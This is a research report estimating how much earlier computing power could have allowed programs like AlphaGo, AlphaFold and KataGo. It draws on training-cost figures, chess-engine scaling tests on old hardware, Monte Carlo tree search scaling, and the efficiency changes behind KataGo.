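Few projects came near these limits. A $10 million machine bought in 2000 could have done about 6 × 10^19 operations in a year. The largest training run that Epoch AI lists for that year, a small neural language model from Montreal, used 6.3 × 10^15, about a ten-thousandth as many. Of the systems it lists before 2010, two language models from 2007 used the most computation. The larger used 1.4 × 10^18 operations and 1,500 processors. Training the version of AlphaGo that played Fan Hui took about 270 times as much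 computation. TD-Gammon, IBM's 1992 backgammon program and an early success for self-play, used only 1.8 × 10^13 operations.

Sevilla and colleagues found that the computing used to train notable systems doubled about every 21 months before 2010, roughly in line with improvements in chips, and about every six months afterwards. Chips did not start improving faster in 2010. In 2023, Epoch AI attributed only about a sixth of the later growth, measured in orders of magnitude, to cheaper GPUs and the rest to higher spending. OpenAI similarly credits the rise mainly to researchers finding ways to use more chips at once and being willing to pay for them.

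AlphaGo was well above the trend. Sevilla and colleagues treat it as the start of a separate class of very large systems, and they attribute that class to the bigger budgets of large companies. This supports the idea that computing budgets had been limiting results. But researchers in 2000 had little evidence that a network 10,000 times larger would be any better, and OpenAI warns that heavy computing sometimes only exposes an algorithm's faults. The low spending of earlier researchers may therefore reflect a lack of ideas as much as a lack of money.

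### What the calculation leaves out

The times in the table cover one successful training run. Cottier and colleagues estimate that developing a large language model, including experiments and failed attempts, takes 1.2 to 4 times as much computing as the final run alone. Those developers already knew roughly what would work, so a team inventing the method would probably have needed a higher multiple, although it could have run many of its experiments on small networks.

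OpenAI assumes that ordinary processors achieve 17% of their rated speed in training, compared with 33% for GPUs. This difference roughly doubles the training times for 1995, 2000 and 2005.

A more serious difficulty is that training a neural network is hard to divide among the thousands of slow processors that a $10 million machine would have had in 2005. Each processor works out a correction from a few examples and sends it to a shared copy of the network. By the time the correction arrives, other processors have changed the network, so the correction is out of date. DeepMind discarded corrections more than 100 steps old, even though it was using only 50 GPUs. OpenAI says that even from 2014 to 2016, large projects used 10 to 100 GPUs because adding more brought little benefit. Better ways of spreading the work, such as processing very large batches of examples at once, became common in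 2016 and 2017.

This is much less of a problem for self-play, since each processor can play its own games. But learning from human games took up 72% of AlphaGo's GPU time. A team in 2005 might have owned enough processors to train AlphaGo and still not known how to use them together. GPUs made this much easier because far fewer chips were needed for the same speed. AlexNet, the image-recognition network that popularised GPU training in 2012, used two cards rated at about 1.6 trillion operations a second each. About 130 of those cards would have matched 50 K40s, and researchers could use nearly that many together a few years later.

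A good desktop computer in 2000 had enough memory for AlphaGo. The policy network has about 3.9 million adjustable numbers, which take up 16 megabytes, and the intermediate results for 16 positions add about 50 megabytes.

Memory would have been a bigger problem for AlphaFold because of its table of residue pairs. A protein with 384 residues has 147,456 pairs, and at 128 numbers per pair the table takes up 75 megabytes. Training has to keep a version of the table from each of the 48 blocks, about 3.6 gigabytes in total, and other parts of the network need memory too. The cards used to train AlexNet had 3 gigabytes each. A team could have used shorter stretches of protein, which would have removed information about distant residues, or recalculated the tables instead of storing them, which would have made training slower.

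Unlike AlphaFold, AlphaGo also needed a fast machine for the match. The single-machine version could run on eight K40 GPUs, which have a combined rated speed of 34 trillion operations a second. Processors that fast would have cost about $1.8 million in 2005. Matching the 176 GPUs used against Fan Hui would have cost about $39 million, far more than the training machine. By 2010 the price of the larger system would have fallen to $2.2 million on the long-run trend, or $500,000 on the GPU trend.

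### Which dates survive large errors

A tenfold error in any of these figures moves a date by four years on the long-run trend, and a hundredfold error moves it by eight. The next table gives the first year in which a $10 million machine could have done the work in twelve months. The first column of dates covers only the final run, and the other two assume ten and a hundred times as much work. Where a date is given as a range, one end comes from the long-run trend and the other from the GPU trend, starting no earlier than 2007.

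| System | Final run only | Ten times the work | A hundred times the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo against Fan Hui | 2003 | 2007 | 2007–2011 |
| AlphaGo against Lee Sedol | 2006 | 2007–2010 | 2013–2014 |
| AlphaFold (2020) | 2007 | 2007–2011 | 2015 |
| KataGo | 2007 | 2007–2011 | 2015–2016 |
| AlphaGo Zero | 2012–2014 | 2018–2021 | 2022 or later |

The tenfold column is the most realistic, because four times the computing for development and twice the time for less efficient processors already multiply to a factor of eight. A hundredfold error is possible but would take several mistakes in the same direction. Epoch AI expects even the estimates it labels "speculative" to be within a factor of 31 of the true value nine times out of ten.

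For the AlphaGo that beat Lee, the tenfold column implies that a well-funded team could have afforded the computing six to nine years before March 2016. Six years is the safer estimate, because it allows time for GPU software to mature and for the match machine to become affordable. With a hundredfold error, the lead falls to two or three years. For AlphaFold, the lead is nine to thirteen years in the tenfold case and about five in the hundredfold case. Computing was therefore a much tighter limit for Go than for protein structure prediction.

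Neither AlphaGo nor AlphaFold could practically have been trained in the 1990s. Even if the estimates were a hundred times too high, a machine bought in 1995 would have needed nearly six years to train the AlphaGo that beat Lee and nine to train AlphaFold. A team at that time would have needed a method that used far less computing. AlphaGo Zero's approach, which used no human games, was barely affordable before DeepMind used it in 2017, so a project around 2010 would have had to start from human games, as the first AlphaGo did.

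## Running modern game programs on old computers

Testing whether an old computer could have run a modern game program is easier than testing whether it could have trained one, because anyone can limit the program to the computing power the old computer had. Most such experiments use chess.

### Stockfish at 1990s speeds

Stockfish is a free chess program that has been among the strongest in the world for over a decade. In August 2020 Hippke, a contributor to the forum LessWrong, published tests of Stockfish 8, a 2016 version that looks ahead and scores positions with a formula rather than a neural network. Hippke ran about 10,000 matches against older programs and against copies of Stockfish that could examine fewer positions, and plotted rating against computing. Hippke then converted the computing into millions of instructions per second (MIPS), a common measure of processor speed, and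 looked up when home computers reached each level.

By this method, Stockfish 8 played at Garry Kasparov's level, 2,850 Elo, with 68 MIPS. A 100 MHz 486 processor, on sale from 1994, ran at 70 MIPS. In 1997, IBM's Deep Blue used 30 processors and 480 special chess chips to beat Kasparov. Hippke put the hardware overhang at about ten years. However, the test gave Stockfish a gigabyte of memory, which hardly any desktop computer had in 1994.

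Hippke (2021), in *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)*, replaced MIPS with measurements of how many positions Stockfish examines per second on real old processors. Hippke started from a public rating list on which Stockfish 8 was rated 3,302 with 22.5 seconds a move on a 2.4 GHz Athlon, or about 17.5 million positions a move. Hippke then repeatedly played the program against a copy with half the time.

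| Positions per move | Elo | Points lost in this halving |
|---|---|---|
| 17,476,000 | 3,302 | – |
| 8,738,000 | 3,288 | 14 |
| 4,369,000 | 3,268 | 20 |
| 2,185,000 | 3,240 | 28 |
| 1,092,000 | 3,205 | 35 |
| 546,000 | 3,097 | 108 |
| 273,000 | 3,030 | 67 |
| 137,000 | 2,977 | 53 |
| 68,000 | 2,802 | 175 |
| 34,000 | 2,716 | 86 |
| 17,000 | 2,439 | 277 |
| 8,500 | 2,238 | 201 |
| 4,300 | 1,903 | 335 |

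The individual steps are noisy, but halving a fast machine's speed clearly does little harm to its play, while halving a very slow machine's speed lowers its rating by hundreds of points.

Hippke estimated that Stockfish could have played at Kasparov's level on a home computer from about 1997, whereas the PC programs of the time reached that level in about 2006. Both dates are probably too late. According to the table, Stockfish needs to search roughly 83,000 positions a move to reach a rating of 2,850. At the speeds Hippke lists, that would take 13 seconds on a 75 MHz Pentium from 1995 (6,200 positions a second) and 83 seconds on a 33 MHz 386 from 1989 (1,000 a second). A tournament game allows about three minutes a move. The 1997 date fits these figures only if the program has one second a move, so Hippke may have confused positions per move with positions per second. Correcting this would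 move the date to about 1989, although a 386 had only a few megabytes of memory and the ratings come from games between computers.

The 2006 date comes from the Swedish Chess Computer Association, which rates programs by playing them against each other on standard machines. As Grace describes, the association ran every program on a 1,200 MHz processor until 2008. Switching to newer machines then raised the average rating by 120 points, more than two years' progress at the usual 50 points a year. PC programs on up-to-date hardware would therefore have reached Kasparov's level around 2004. That leaves a gap of between seven and fifteen years.

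Companies sold chess programs and competed to have the best one, and IBM paid for Deep Blue. If a gap of about ten years can occur even in a field with this kind of investment, a similar gap in Go would be weak evidence that Go was underfunded.

### Old programs on new computers

In *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?*, Christiano (2021) offered up to $10,000 for an experiment that ran the comparison in both directions. Programmers write for the machines they have, so a new program on a new machine is both better in general and better suited to the hardware. Running the new program on an old machine isolates the general improvement. Giving the old program more computing power until it matches the new one measures both advantages together.

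Hippke's first attempt, described in *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* (2021), used Rebel 6, one of the leading programs of the 1990s. Stockfish won all 1,000 games, so Hippke could not tell how much extra computing Rebel needed to match it. Hippke then tested Stockfish 3, from 2013, against Stockfish 13, from 2021. The older version needed about 32 times as much computing to play equally well, while good home processors had become only 8 times faster in those eight years.

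Stockfish 3 gained 189 rating points when given eight times the computing power. The full gap between the versions was 379 points on a list that includes many programs, and 631 in Stockfish's own tests, where it plays only itself. Hardware therefore accounts for 30–50% of the improvement, depending on the list, and software for the rest. The games lasted 30 seconds or less, so the split might differ at tournament speed.

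Christiano used Hippke's data for a comparison over a longer period, starting with Fritz, which won the world computer championship in 1995. With modern software, a team could have won that championship while spending about one-fiftieth as much on computing. Modern hardware would have reduced the spending by far more than a factor of 1,000. At the long-run rate of decline in computing prices, a 50-fold drop takes about seven years.

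If the target is the strength of 2015 programs instead, software looks much more important. As Hippke's table shows, a program's rating rises steeply with computing at first and then flattens. Fritz's 1995 strength was low enough for faster machines to reach easily, but an old program's rating flattens well below 2015 strength, so reaching that level might take an enormous amount of computing or be impossible.

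A simple formula gives the same pattern. Suppose strength is ln(ln C) + s, where C is computing power and s is the quality of the software, and ln C and s both grow in proportion to time, t. Hardware then adds 1/t a year and software adds 1, so hardware matters most at the beginning and software matters most later. Real programs may not follow this formula, but it shows how the same history can support opposite answers about which mattered more, depending on the period examined.

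For the question of timing, the useful direction is a modern program on an old machine, which tests the hardware alone.

### KataGo on a home computer

Neural-network programs perform less well on slow machines. Hippke estimated that Leela Chess Zero, a neural-network program modelled on AlphaZero, would reach about 3,000 Elo on a 200 MHz Pentium, and that Stockfish 8 needed half as much computing to reach the same level. Leela falls further behind on slower machines. A large network needs billions of operations to evaluate one position, so a slow processor may not have time for a useful search.

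Go appears to have no equivalent of Hippke's tests, but published speeds for KataGo allow a rough estimate. According to its release notes, KataGo runs 5 to 20 playouts a second on an ordinary processor with its networks of 15 or 20 blocks (groups of layers). A playout here means evaluating one more position with the network, not playing a game to the end. Newer processors have instructions that roughly double the speed, according to the notes.

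Hippke's chess measurements can be used to compare the speeds of old and new machines. A typical four-core processor from 2020 examines about 7.8 million positions a second, an Athlon 64 of the kind on sale in 2005 examines 721,000, and the 1995 Pentium examines 6,200. If these ratios are doubled to allow for the instructions the older processors lack, the 2005 machine is 22 times slower than the 2020 one, and the 1995 machine is 2,500 times slower.

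Counting operations provides a check. AlphaGo's policy network takes about 2.8 billion operations per position. The Athlon is rated at about 8.8 billion operations a second and the Pentium at about 75 million. The table is based on the assumption that each processor achieves 17% of its rated speed.

| Time to evaluate one position | 2005 PC | 1995 PC |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo's policy network | 2 seconds | 4 minutes |
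| KataGo, 15 or 20 blocks | 1–4 seconds | 2–8 minutes |
| KataGo, 40 blocks | 9 seconds | 17 minutes |

The last row assumes that a 40-block network takes twice as long as a 20-block one at the slow end of KataGo's range. Any of these times could be wrong by a factor of three. Tom's Hardware's *Benchmark Marathon* found that a 3.06 GHz Pentium 4 compressed video 26 times as fast as a 166 MHz Pentium from 1996. This suggests a smaller gap between the 1995 and 2005 machines than the chess figures do.

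Limited memory would have made these programs awkward to run in 1995, but probably not impossible. A 20-block network has about 24 million adjustable numbers, which take up 94 megabytes, more than a home computer had. But the program needs only one layer at a time, so it could read each layer from disk when needed.

KataGo plays well with very little search. According to a commenter on Christiano's post, it ranks 5 dan on an internet server using one processor core and one playout a move. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) tested a later, 40-block network and estimated its rating on a scale used for professionals. By that estimate, the network was about as strong as a weak professional without search, would rank in the world's top 500 with 8 playouts a move, and was superhuman with more than 128.

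On the 2005 PC, 8 playouts with that network would take a little over a minute, about the time per move in AlphaGo's match with Lee Sedol. Running 128 playouts would take 18 minutes, so a few dozen such PCs could have played superhuman Go at match speed, even if dividing the work among them lost some efficiency. A home computer from 1995 would need more than a day to play 100 moves at weak professional level.

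These requirements are much lower than those of the first AlphaGo, whose single-machine version would have needed about $1.8 million of processors in 2005. The difference comes mainly from better networks, which need less search to play well. Running a network could also take less computation. In *Improving Model and Search for Computer Go* (2021), a design originally meant for mobile phones clearly beat the standard kind used in AlphaGo Zero when both played without search.

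### Tree search without neural networks

One network evaluation can replace a lot of search. In *Move Evaluation in Go Using Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, Maddison, Huang and colleagues (2014) trained a 12-layer network on professional games and had it play its highest-rated move without looking ahead. The network matched a leading Monte Carlo tree search program that simulated two million positions per move. This raises the question of whether a well-funded team could have bought more search instead of using networks.

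In 2008 MoGo, a program developed largely at the French research institute Inria, used 800 processor cores to play an exhibition match against a professional, Kim, who thought giving it eight stones would make for a hard game. MoGo's programmers said the program won 63% of games against a version with half the computing power. That is a gain of 92 Elo points, or 0.4 stones on the scale used earlier. At that rate, gaining eight stones would take 20 doublings, or about a million times as much computing power. The largest supercomputers of the time had around 128,000 processors, 160 times as many as MoGo used. Using that many would have added about three stones.

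Even this assumes every doubling helps equally. Bourki, Chaslot and colleagues (2010) tested that assumption in *Scalability and Parallelization of Monte-Carlo Tree Search* by playing MoGo against a copy of itself that simulated twice as many games per move.

| Simulations per move before doubling | Games won after doubling | Gain in Elo |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 90.5% | 390 |
| 4,000 | 84.5% | 295 |
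| 16,000 | 80.2% | 243 |
| 256,000 | 58.5% | 60 |

The gain against people or other programs would be smaller still, because self-play exaggerates improvements.

Bourki and colleagues also found positions where more search did not help. Their examples were capturing races, where each player tries to surround a group of stones before losing one of their own. In one position Black had already won the race and should have played elsewhere, as any beginner could see. MoGo got this right every time with 1,000 simulations, but only 58% of the time with 30,000. Its semi-random games produced a consistent error in such fights, which averaging more games didn't remove. The researchers added a separate program that could solve the races, but no version of MoGo that used it beat the original.

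Richard Segal, who ran the program Fuego on IBM machines, came to a similar conclusion. Segal played two copies of Fuego against each other, giving one twice as much time, and found that each further doubling gained less and the fitted curve levelled off. In 2011 Segal guessed that Fuego on a 32-core competition machine was within 500 rating points of its limit, and 200 to 300 points weaker than the best programs, including Zen. By these guesses, Fuego's limit was about one stone above Zen. Zen reached 5 dan that year and was still four stones short of a top professional.

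Other programmers on the same mailing list disagreed. Don Dailey pointed out that Segal's published curve put the limit 4,154 points above Fuego playing at one minute a game. At 100 points a rank, that would be 41 ranks, far beyond any human. Nick Wedd objected that shrinking gains need not lead to a limit, since log(log N) grows ever more slowly but without limit.

Dailey's argument is weaker than it looks because the 4,154 points come from self-play and can't be converted directly into human ranks. Wedd is right about the mathematics, but growth as slow as log(log N) would have helped little in practice. Going from a million simulations to a trillion would gain only as much as going from a thousand to a million.

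Making many processors work together was not the main difficulty. *Performance analysis of a 240 thread tournament level MCTS Go program* (2014) reports Segal's finding that, on an idealised machine with long games, Fuego made almost perfect use of 64 parallel searches and continued to improve up to 512. MoGo also scaled well to 32 machines. A well-funded team could have bought a much larger search, but it would have gained little strength from it.

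Better software helped more than extra hardware. At the 2009 Computer Olympiad, the Go program Zen beat Fuego and MoGo while running on a single four-core machine, even though Fuego had 80 cores and MoGo had 640.

### The cost of making the program

All the tests on old hardware start with a finished program, so they measure the computing needed to run it and leave out the work of creating it. That omission matters even for Stockfish, which needs no large training run. Its developers play thousands of fast games to check each change. An hour of such testing on a good 2021 processor would take the 1995 Pentium about 16 months. Although programmers in 1995 could have run Stockfish 8, they could not have improved their own programs this way.

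Christiano wanted to exclude opening books, endgame tables and learned rules of thumb from the comparison if producing them took more computing than a team of that era could have obtained. For chess, Hippke considered these a minor factor. The largest endgame tables take up 140 terabytes but add only about 50 points. For Go, Christiano's exclusion would remove KataGo's neural network, which was trained with modern computing and provides nearly all of the program's strength.

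The tests therefore suggest that training would have limited an early Go project more than running the finished program. In 2005 a home computer could have run KataGo at professional level, but by the earlier estimates a $10 million machine would have taken about four years to train it. The team would also have had to design the network and commit to four years of training without knowing that it would work.

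## How cheaply later teams repeated the results

David Wu trained his Go program KataGo in 2019 in 19 days on fewer than 30 GPUs. Shortly before, a team at Facebook had used about 50 times as much GPU time on a program of similar strength. If the first superhuman programs also used far more computing than necessary, an earlier team could have built one on older hardware, provided it found the more efficient method. Even so, a $10 million machine from 2005 would have needed years to train KataGo.

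### What AlphaGo Zero cost

Later teams mostly copied AlphaGo Zero, which learned without human games, rather than the AlphaGo that beat Lee Sedol. Estimates of AlphaGo Zero's cost range from about $3 million to $35 million, largely because they cover different things.

*How much did AlphaGo Zero cost?* (2018) estimates the cost from DeepMind's statement that the program played 4.9 million games in three days, taking 0.4 seconds per move on machines with four TPUs (Google's neural-network chips) each. DeepMind didn't say how many machines it used, but at 211 moves per game it would have needed 1,595, or 6,380 TPUs. Renting these from Google at $6.50 per TPU-hour would have cost $3.0 million. DeepMind also trained a larger version for 40 days, which by the same method would have cost $35.4 million.

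Google presumably paid much less than the rental price it charges customers. The earlier figure of about $3 million from Carey covers only the final 40-day run. With trial runs, the estimate rises to $3–10 million. Carey also quotes Hassabis as saying that the hardware cost as much as $35 million. That figure matches the rental estimate only by coincidence, since it is the purchase price of machines that DeepMind also used for other projects.

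Most of the spending on AlphaGo Zero went on making it much stronger than it needed to be to beat Lee. Thirty-six hours into the three-day run, it overtook the version of AlphaGo that had beaten him. By then the run had used about $1.5 million of computing at rental prices, about 4% of the cost of the 40-day run.

### Copying the method was not cheap

Facebook's ELF OpenGo program was a close copy of AlphaGo Zero and its successor AlphaZero. *ELF OpenGo* (Tian, Ma and colleagues, 2019) describes a 16-day training run on 2,000 Nvidia V100 GPUs, which produced 20 million self-play games. The program became superhuman after nine days. An earlier prototype had won all 20 of its games against four professionals ranked in the world's top 30. The prototype ran on one GPU and took up to 50 seconds a move, while the professionals could think for as long as they liked.

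Tian and colleagues consider ELF roughly comparable to the three-day version of AlphaGo Zero, not the 40-day one. The table compares the chip time each run used. The TPU figure for AlphaGo Zero comes from the cost estimate above, and the others come from *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (Wu, 2020).

| Program | Chips | Chip-years |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero, three-day run | about 6,380 TPUs | 52 |
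| AlphaZero | 5,000 TPUs | 41 |
| ELF OpenGo, up to its final version | 2,000 V100 GPUs | 74 |
| KataGo | about 27 V100 GPUs | 1.4 |

TPUs and V100s are different chips, so the first two rows are only roughly comparable with the others, but there is no sign that copying DeepMind's method took much less computing power. Facebook AI (2019) acknowledged that most researchers couldn't afford to repeat the training even with its code, and released the games and 1,500 intermediate networks to spare them from doing so.

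Leela Zero, an open-source project, relied on computing time donated by volunteers. According to *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, Wu's post on the website of his employer, the trading firm Jane Street, the project needed more than a year to reach the top level. Its last networks were stronger than ELF's but twice as deep. The organisers spent little because the volunteers paid for the electricity and hardware. Leela Zero also trained partly on games from ELF's networks, so its own computing was only part of what it took to reach that strength.

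### How KataGo reduced the computing

After its 19-day run, KataGo's final network won about 60% of 400 games against ELF's final version. Both teams used V100s, so the 50-fold saving did not come from cheaper hardware.

However, KataGo's efficiency gain looks larger against ELF than against AlphaGo Zero, because ELF played about 17 million games to reach its final version, whereas AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million in its three-day run. KataGo played 4.2 million, averaging about 400 playouts per move for most of the run, compared with 1,600 for the other two. It also used smaller, faster networks for the first week. Counting operations from these figures gives a total of about 2 × 10^21 FLOP for KataGo, roughly a tenth of what AlphaGo Zero used in three days. This is half the rough figure used earlier for KataGo, and about the same as the estimate for the version of AlphaGo that beat Lee.

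Wu tested six changes by repeating about two days of training without each one. The table gives the resulting loss in rating and how many times as much training was needed to make up for it.

| Change removed | Elo lost | Training needed for the same rating |
|---|---|---|
| Varying the depth of search | 87 | 1.37 times |
| Forced playouts and pruning | 53 | 1.25 times |
| Whole-board information (global pooling) | 176 | 1.60 times |
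| Predicting the opponent's reply | 74 | 1.30 times |
| Predicting territory and score | 190 | 1.65 times |
| Go-specific inputs and shortcuts | 161 | 1.55 times |

The first change was to vary the depth of search during self-play. Each game provides many examples of good moves but only one result, so the network learns to choose moves faster than it learns to judge who is winning. Shallower searches allow more games, and therefore more results, but deeper searches produce better examples of moves. KataGo searched a random quarter of its turns deeply, at first with 600 playouts, and the rest with only 100. It trained only on the deeply searched turns. The average was 225 playouts per turn, so the same computing produced more than twice as many games as searching every turn deeply would have.

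Forced playouts help KataGo discover unexpected moves. Like AlphaGo Zero, KataGo adds random noise to the network's move probabilities so that the search occasionally tries something new. But a good new move can look bad at first, and the search then abandons it. KataGo therefore gives every move it tries at least √(2PN) playouts, where P is the move's probability after adding noise and N is the number of playouts so far. A move with a probability of 1% gets three or four in a search of 600. Most of these moves are bad, so KataGo removes the extra playouts from the training data unless the move turned out well. Otherwise the network would learn to recommend moves that the search tried only because it was forced to.

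KataGo uses global pooling, which calculates averages and maximums over the whole board and passes them to every point. Without it, information needs many layers to cross the board, because an ordinary layer combines each point only with its neighbours. Global pooling matters in a ko, a repeating capture in which the right move often depends on threats elsewhere.

Two of the changes give the network more to predict. One adds the opponent's next move, and the other adds the final owner of each point and the winning margin. If a player loses because the network misjudged one corner, the result alone doesn't show where the mistake was. Comparing the predicted and actual owners of each point locates the error, so training can correct the network's judgment of that corner.

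The Go-specific inputs give the network information it would otherwise have to learn, such as whether a ladder will succeed. A ladder is a chase across the board. Beginners quickly learn to read ladders, but ELF never fully mastered them in 20 million games. A short conventional program can check a ladder almost immediately.

Multiplying the six factors gives a 9.1-fold total saving in computing. Wu thinks this is too low because some of the changes were becoming more useful as training went on. The figure also omits the saving from starting with small networks, as Leela Zero had also done. KataGo's first network needed about one twenty-fourth as much computing per position as its last.

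Even the programs trained in the two-day tests reached roughly the strength of a human professional, without using any human games. The training used the equivalent of 2.5 billion evaluations by the full-size network, or about 4 × 10^19 FLOP, which is a ninth of the estimate for the AlphaGo that beat Fan Hui. By the earlier price estimates, a $10 million machine bought in 2000 could have done this training in about eight months. A program of that strength would still have lost to Lee, and the estimate excludes the work of inventing the method.

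### Jang's rebuild in 2026

In 2026, Eric Jang, who used to work on robotics at Google DeepMind, built a Go program called AutoGo, using Anthropic's AI model Claude to write code and run experiments. He told Dwarkesh that the exploratory work used about $4,000 of donated computing and the final run about $3,000. Jang reports in *AutoGo* that the best version won 77% of its games against a recent KataGo network, a lead of about 210 Elo points.

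AutoGo is clearly a strong program, but its lead is hard to interpret because it had trained to beat KataGo networks. A program trained against one opponent can learn to exploit that opponent's weaknesses without playing as well against others. In Go Magic's *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, Wu says researchers found that KataGo misjudges groups of stones that form a loop, and that adding examples to its training had only partly fixed this. At the time of the Dwarkesh interview, Jang was still checking whether AutoGo could also reach a high level from scratch.

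Faster hardware could explain much of the fall in price since KataGo. KataGo's 19-day run used about 12,300 GPU-hours, which would cost $37,000 at $3 an hour for a V100, or twelve times as much as Jang's final run. GPU performance per dollar has doubled about every two and a half years, so the same work would be about seven times cheaper after nearly seven years. Better methods would then account for less than a factor of two, even though AutoGo had a superhuman opponent to learn from and KataGo did not.

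Jang found that some of KataGo's extra prediction tasks were unnecessary for a program that started by training against KataGo itself. Training first on small boards still helped, because the network could learn to judge finished positions there. The AI tools mainly saved labour by letting one person do work that had once needed a team, so this result is of little use in estimating what a team could have done in 2005.

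### Repeating AlphaFold

In protein structure prediction, training was a smaller expense to begin with. By the estimates used earlier, one run of the 2020 AlphaFold would have used up about $45,000 of equipment at 2015 prices, and less by the time DeepMind trained it. Even a hundred runs would have cost $4.5 million, which a project employing a large team for several years could probably have afforded. Cheaper training would have helped small groups try more ideas, but it would have made little difference to a well-funded one.

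RoseTTAFold is better evidence of the value of knowing what to build, because it followed AlphaFold too quickly for cheaper hardware to have made much difference. A mainly academic group achieved most of AlphaFold's improvement in accuracy within months, which suggests that a lack of computing power had not been holding the group back. But its members had spent years on structure prediction, so a new team would have needed longer, and the remaining improvement may have been the hardest part.

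### Could anyone have found the cheap method first?

KataGo shows that DeepMind used more computing power than it needed, and some of this was deliberate. In the Go Magic podcast interview, Wu said DeepMind had avoided game-specific improvements to show how well a simple, general method could learn. This left many easy gains for other people, which was one reason Wu took up the problem when he did. A team that only wanted to win at Go would have had no reason to avoid those improvements.

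The original AlphaGo also had parts that later programs did without. DeepMind (2017) explained that AlphaGo Zero combined the policy and value networks into one and dropped the quick play-outs to the end of the game. Jang considers those play-outs unnecessary, though it is easier to tell which parts a program needs once it works.

Four of KataGo's six tested changes did not depend on AlphaGo Zero. Facebook's darkforest had already learned to predict future moves from human games, and early Go networks had used Go-specific inputs. Another group had tried predicting territory in a program that learned from existing games. Global pooling resembles a method from image recognition and does not require self-play. Together, these four changes account for a factor of 5.3 within the overall factor of 9.1.

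The other two, varying the depth of search and forcing playouts, account for a 1.7-fold speedup and make sense only in a program that trains its network to imitate its own search. That training method came from AlphaGo Zero, and the kind of self-play run that all six changes speed up would not have existed without it.

Most of the measured saving therefore came from ideas that somebody could have had without seeing AlphaGo Zero. Nearly all of these ideas improve a deep neural network that already plays Go, and such networks appeared only around 2014, so it does not follow that somebody could have had the ideas in 2005. The tests that measured the saving also used self-play, and the same changes might have helped less in a program that learned mainly from human games.

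Knowing that the goal was reachable may have helped later teams more than any of these techniques. Most Go researchers outside DeepMind had not expected a champion-level program soon, according to *Reproducibility via Crowdsourced Reverse Engineering* (2019), a case study of efforts to rebuild AlphaZero. After 2017, researchers knew that a network could become superhuman by playing itself, and roughly how many games that would take.

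Knowing that a method works is particularly valuable when a program has bugs, as these programs did. In Jane Street's *Updates and a New Run*, Wu reports that after major fixes and minor optimisations, KataGo passed the level of an earlier one-week run in just over three days, on slightly less hardware. Bugs also slowed the first 10–15% of Leela Zero's training. Since DeepMind had shown that the method worked, disappointing results were a reason to look for mistakes. A team trying it for the first time could easily have concluded that neural networks were bad at Go, and a funder might well have agreed.

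Copying the method took some experimentation, even with DeepMind's papers. Tian and colleagues could take the number of playouts per move and the number of stored games from the papers, but had to choose two important search settings themselves. Jang told Dwarkesh that being first always takes much more computing than catching up, partly because the first team is trying to get something working at all and has little reason to make it efficient.

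KataGo's 50-fold saving in computing therefore matters less than it first appears for estimating how much earlier a program could have beaten a top professional. The AlphaGo that beat Lee Sedol started from human games and used about as much computing as KataGo's whole run, so a team willing to use human games could already succeed with fairly little computing. KataGo's methods might have reduced that amount several-fold, but a first team would probably have used much of the saving on failed attempts.

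## Which ideas behind AlphaGo existed earlier

Deep neural networks that could play Go appeared only at the end of 2014, but most of AlphaGo's other parts were much older, some dating from the early 1990s. The history of these older parts shows why early attempts to use them produced such weak programs.

### Learning from self-play

TD-Gammon, the 1992 backgammon program, used self-play to train a small neural network that estimated a player's chance of winning. After each move, temporal-difference learning shifts the estimate for the previous position towards the estimate for the new one:

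V(s_t) ← V(s_t) + α[V(s_{t+1}) − V(s_t)]

Here V is the estimate, s_t is the position at move t, and α is a small step size. At the end of the game, the actual result replaces the final estimate, so over many games information about who won spreads back to the estimates for earlier positions. TD-Gammon searched only two moves ahead and could compete with the best human players.

In 1994 Schraudolph, Dayan and Sejnowski, in *Temporal Difference Learning of Position Evaluation in the Game of Go*, applied the method to Go on a small 9-by-9 board. Go has no dice, so a network that always chose the move it rated highest would repeat the same game. They therefore chose moves partly at random, with each move's probability rising exponentially with the network's rating of it. Their first network needed 659,000 games to beat Wally, a weak free program.

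A better design did the same in about 3,000 games. It used convolution, applying the same small filters at every point on the board, and it predicted both the score and who would own each point. KataGo's developer found the same kind of prediction valuable 25 years later. A version with fewer than 500 adjustable numbers, trained against other programs, beat a commercial Go program at one of its lower settings.

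By 1994 researchers had already tried self-play and convolution together in Go. Their networks played the opening better than the complicated fights that followed. AlphaGo's policy network had nearly 8,000 times as many parameters as theirs, and its value network learned from 10,000 times as many games.

*The Integration of A Priori Knowledge into a Go Playing Neural Network* (Enzenberger, 1996) described NeuroGo, which also learned from self-play but started with some expert knowledge. According to Maddison and colleagues, NeuroGo combined with a conventional search matched GNU Go, a free program with hand-written rules, on the small board. On the full board it reached only about 13 kyu, seven ranks below the best program of 1997.

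### Random games and tree search

In 1993 the physicist Bernd Brügmann showed that a program with almost no knowledge of Go could choose sensible moves by trying random continuations. Schraudolph and colleagues called its play "respectable (though inefficient)". Later programs of this kind reached weak amateur level.

The trouble with plain random sampling is that it counts foolish replies as heavily as good ones. A move that sets an obvious trap looks excellent if most random replies fall into it. In 2006 Rémi Coulom, and separately Levente Kocsis and Csaba Szepesvári, published versions of Monte Carlo tree search, which reduces this problem by sampling good replies more often. Kocsis and Szepesvári's rule, called UCT, chooses the move with the highest value of

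average result + c√(ln N / n)

where N is the number of times the search has visited the position, n is the number of times it has tried the move, and c sets how much it explores. The second term favours neglected moves. With enough sampling, the search converges on the best move.

MoGo adopted UCT in the same year and became the first strong program to use it. Its developers soon added learned estimates to give the search a better starting point in new positions.

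Someone could have written down the UCT rule in 1993, but it would have been less useful then because computers were slower. AlphaGo played about 1,000 quick play-outs a second on each processor thread. Judging by the chess speeds used earlier in this report, a home computer from 1995 would have managed about three. A large research machine could have played many more, so the thirteen years between Brügmann's program and UCT may partly reflect a missed opportunity.

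### Predicting expert moves

*Bayesian Pattern Ranking for Move Prediction in the Game of Go* (Stern, Herbrich and Graepel, 2006) describes a system that learned to predict expert moves from records of 181,000 games. It collected 12 million patterns of stones from those games and learned how strongly experts preferred each one. Its first choice matched the expert's move 34% of the time. It was good at standard openings, where it could match large patterns, but weak in fights that required reading ahead. Stern and colleagues suggested using its predictions to guide a tree search or random sampling.

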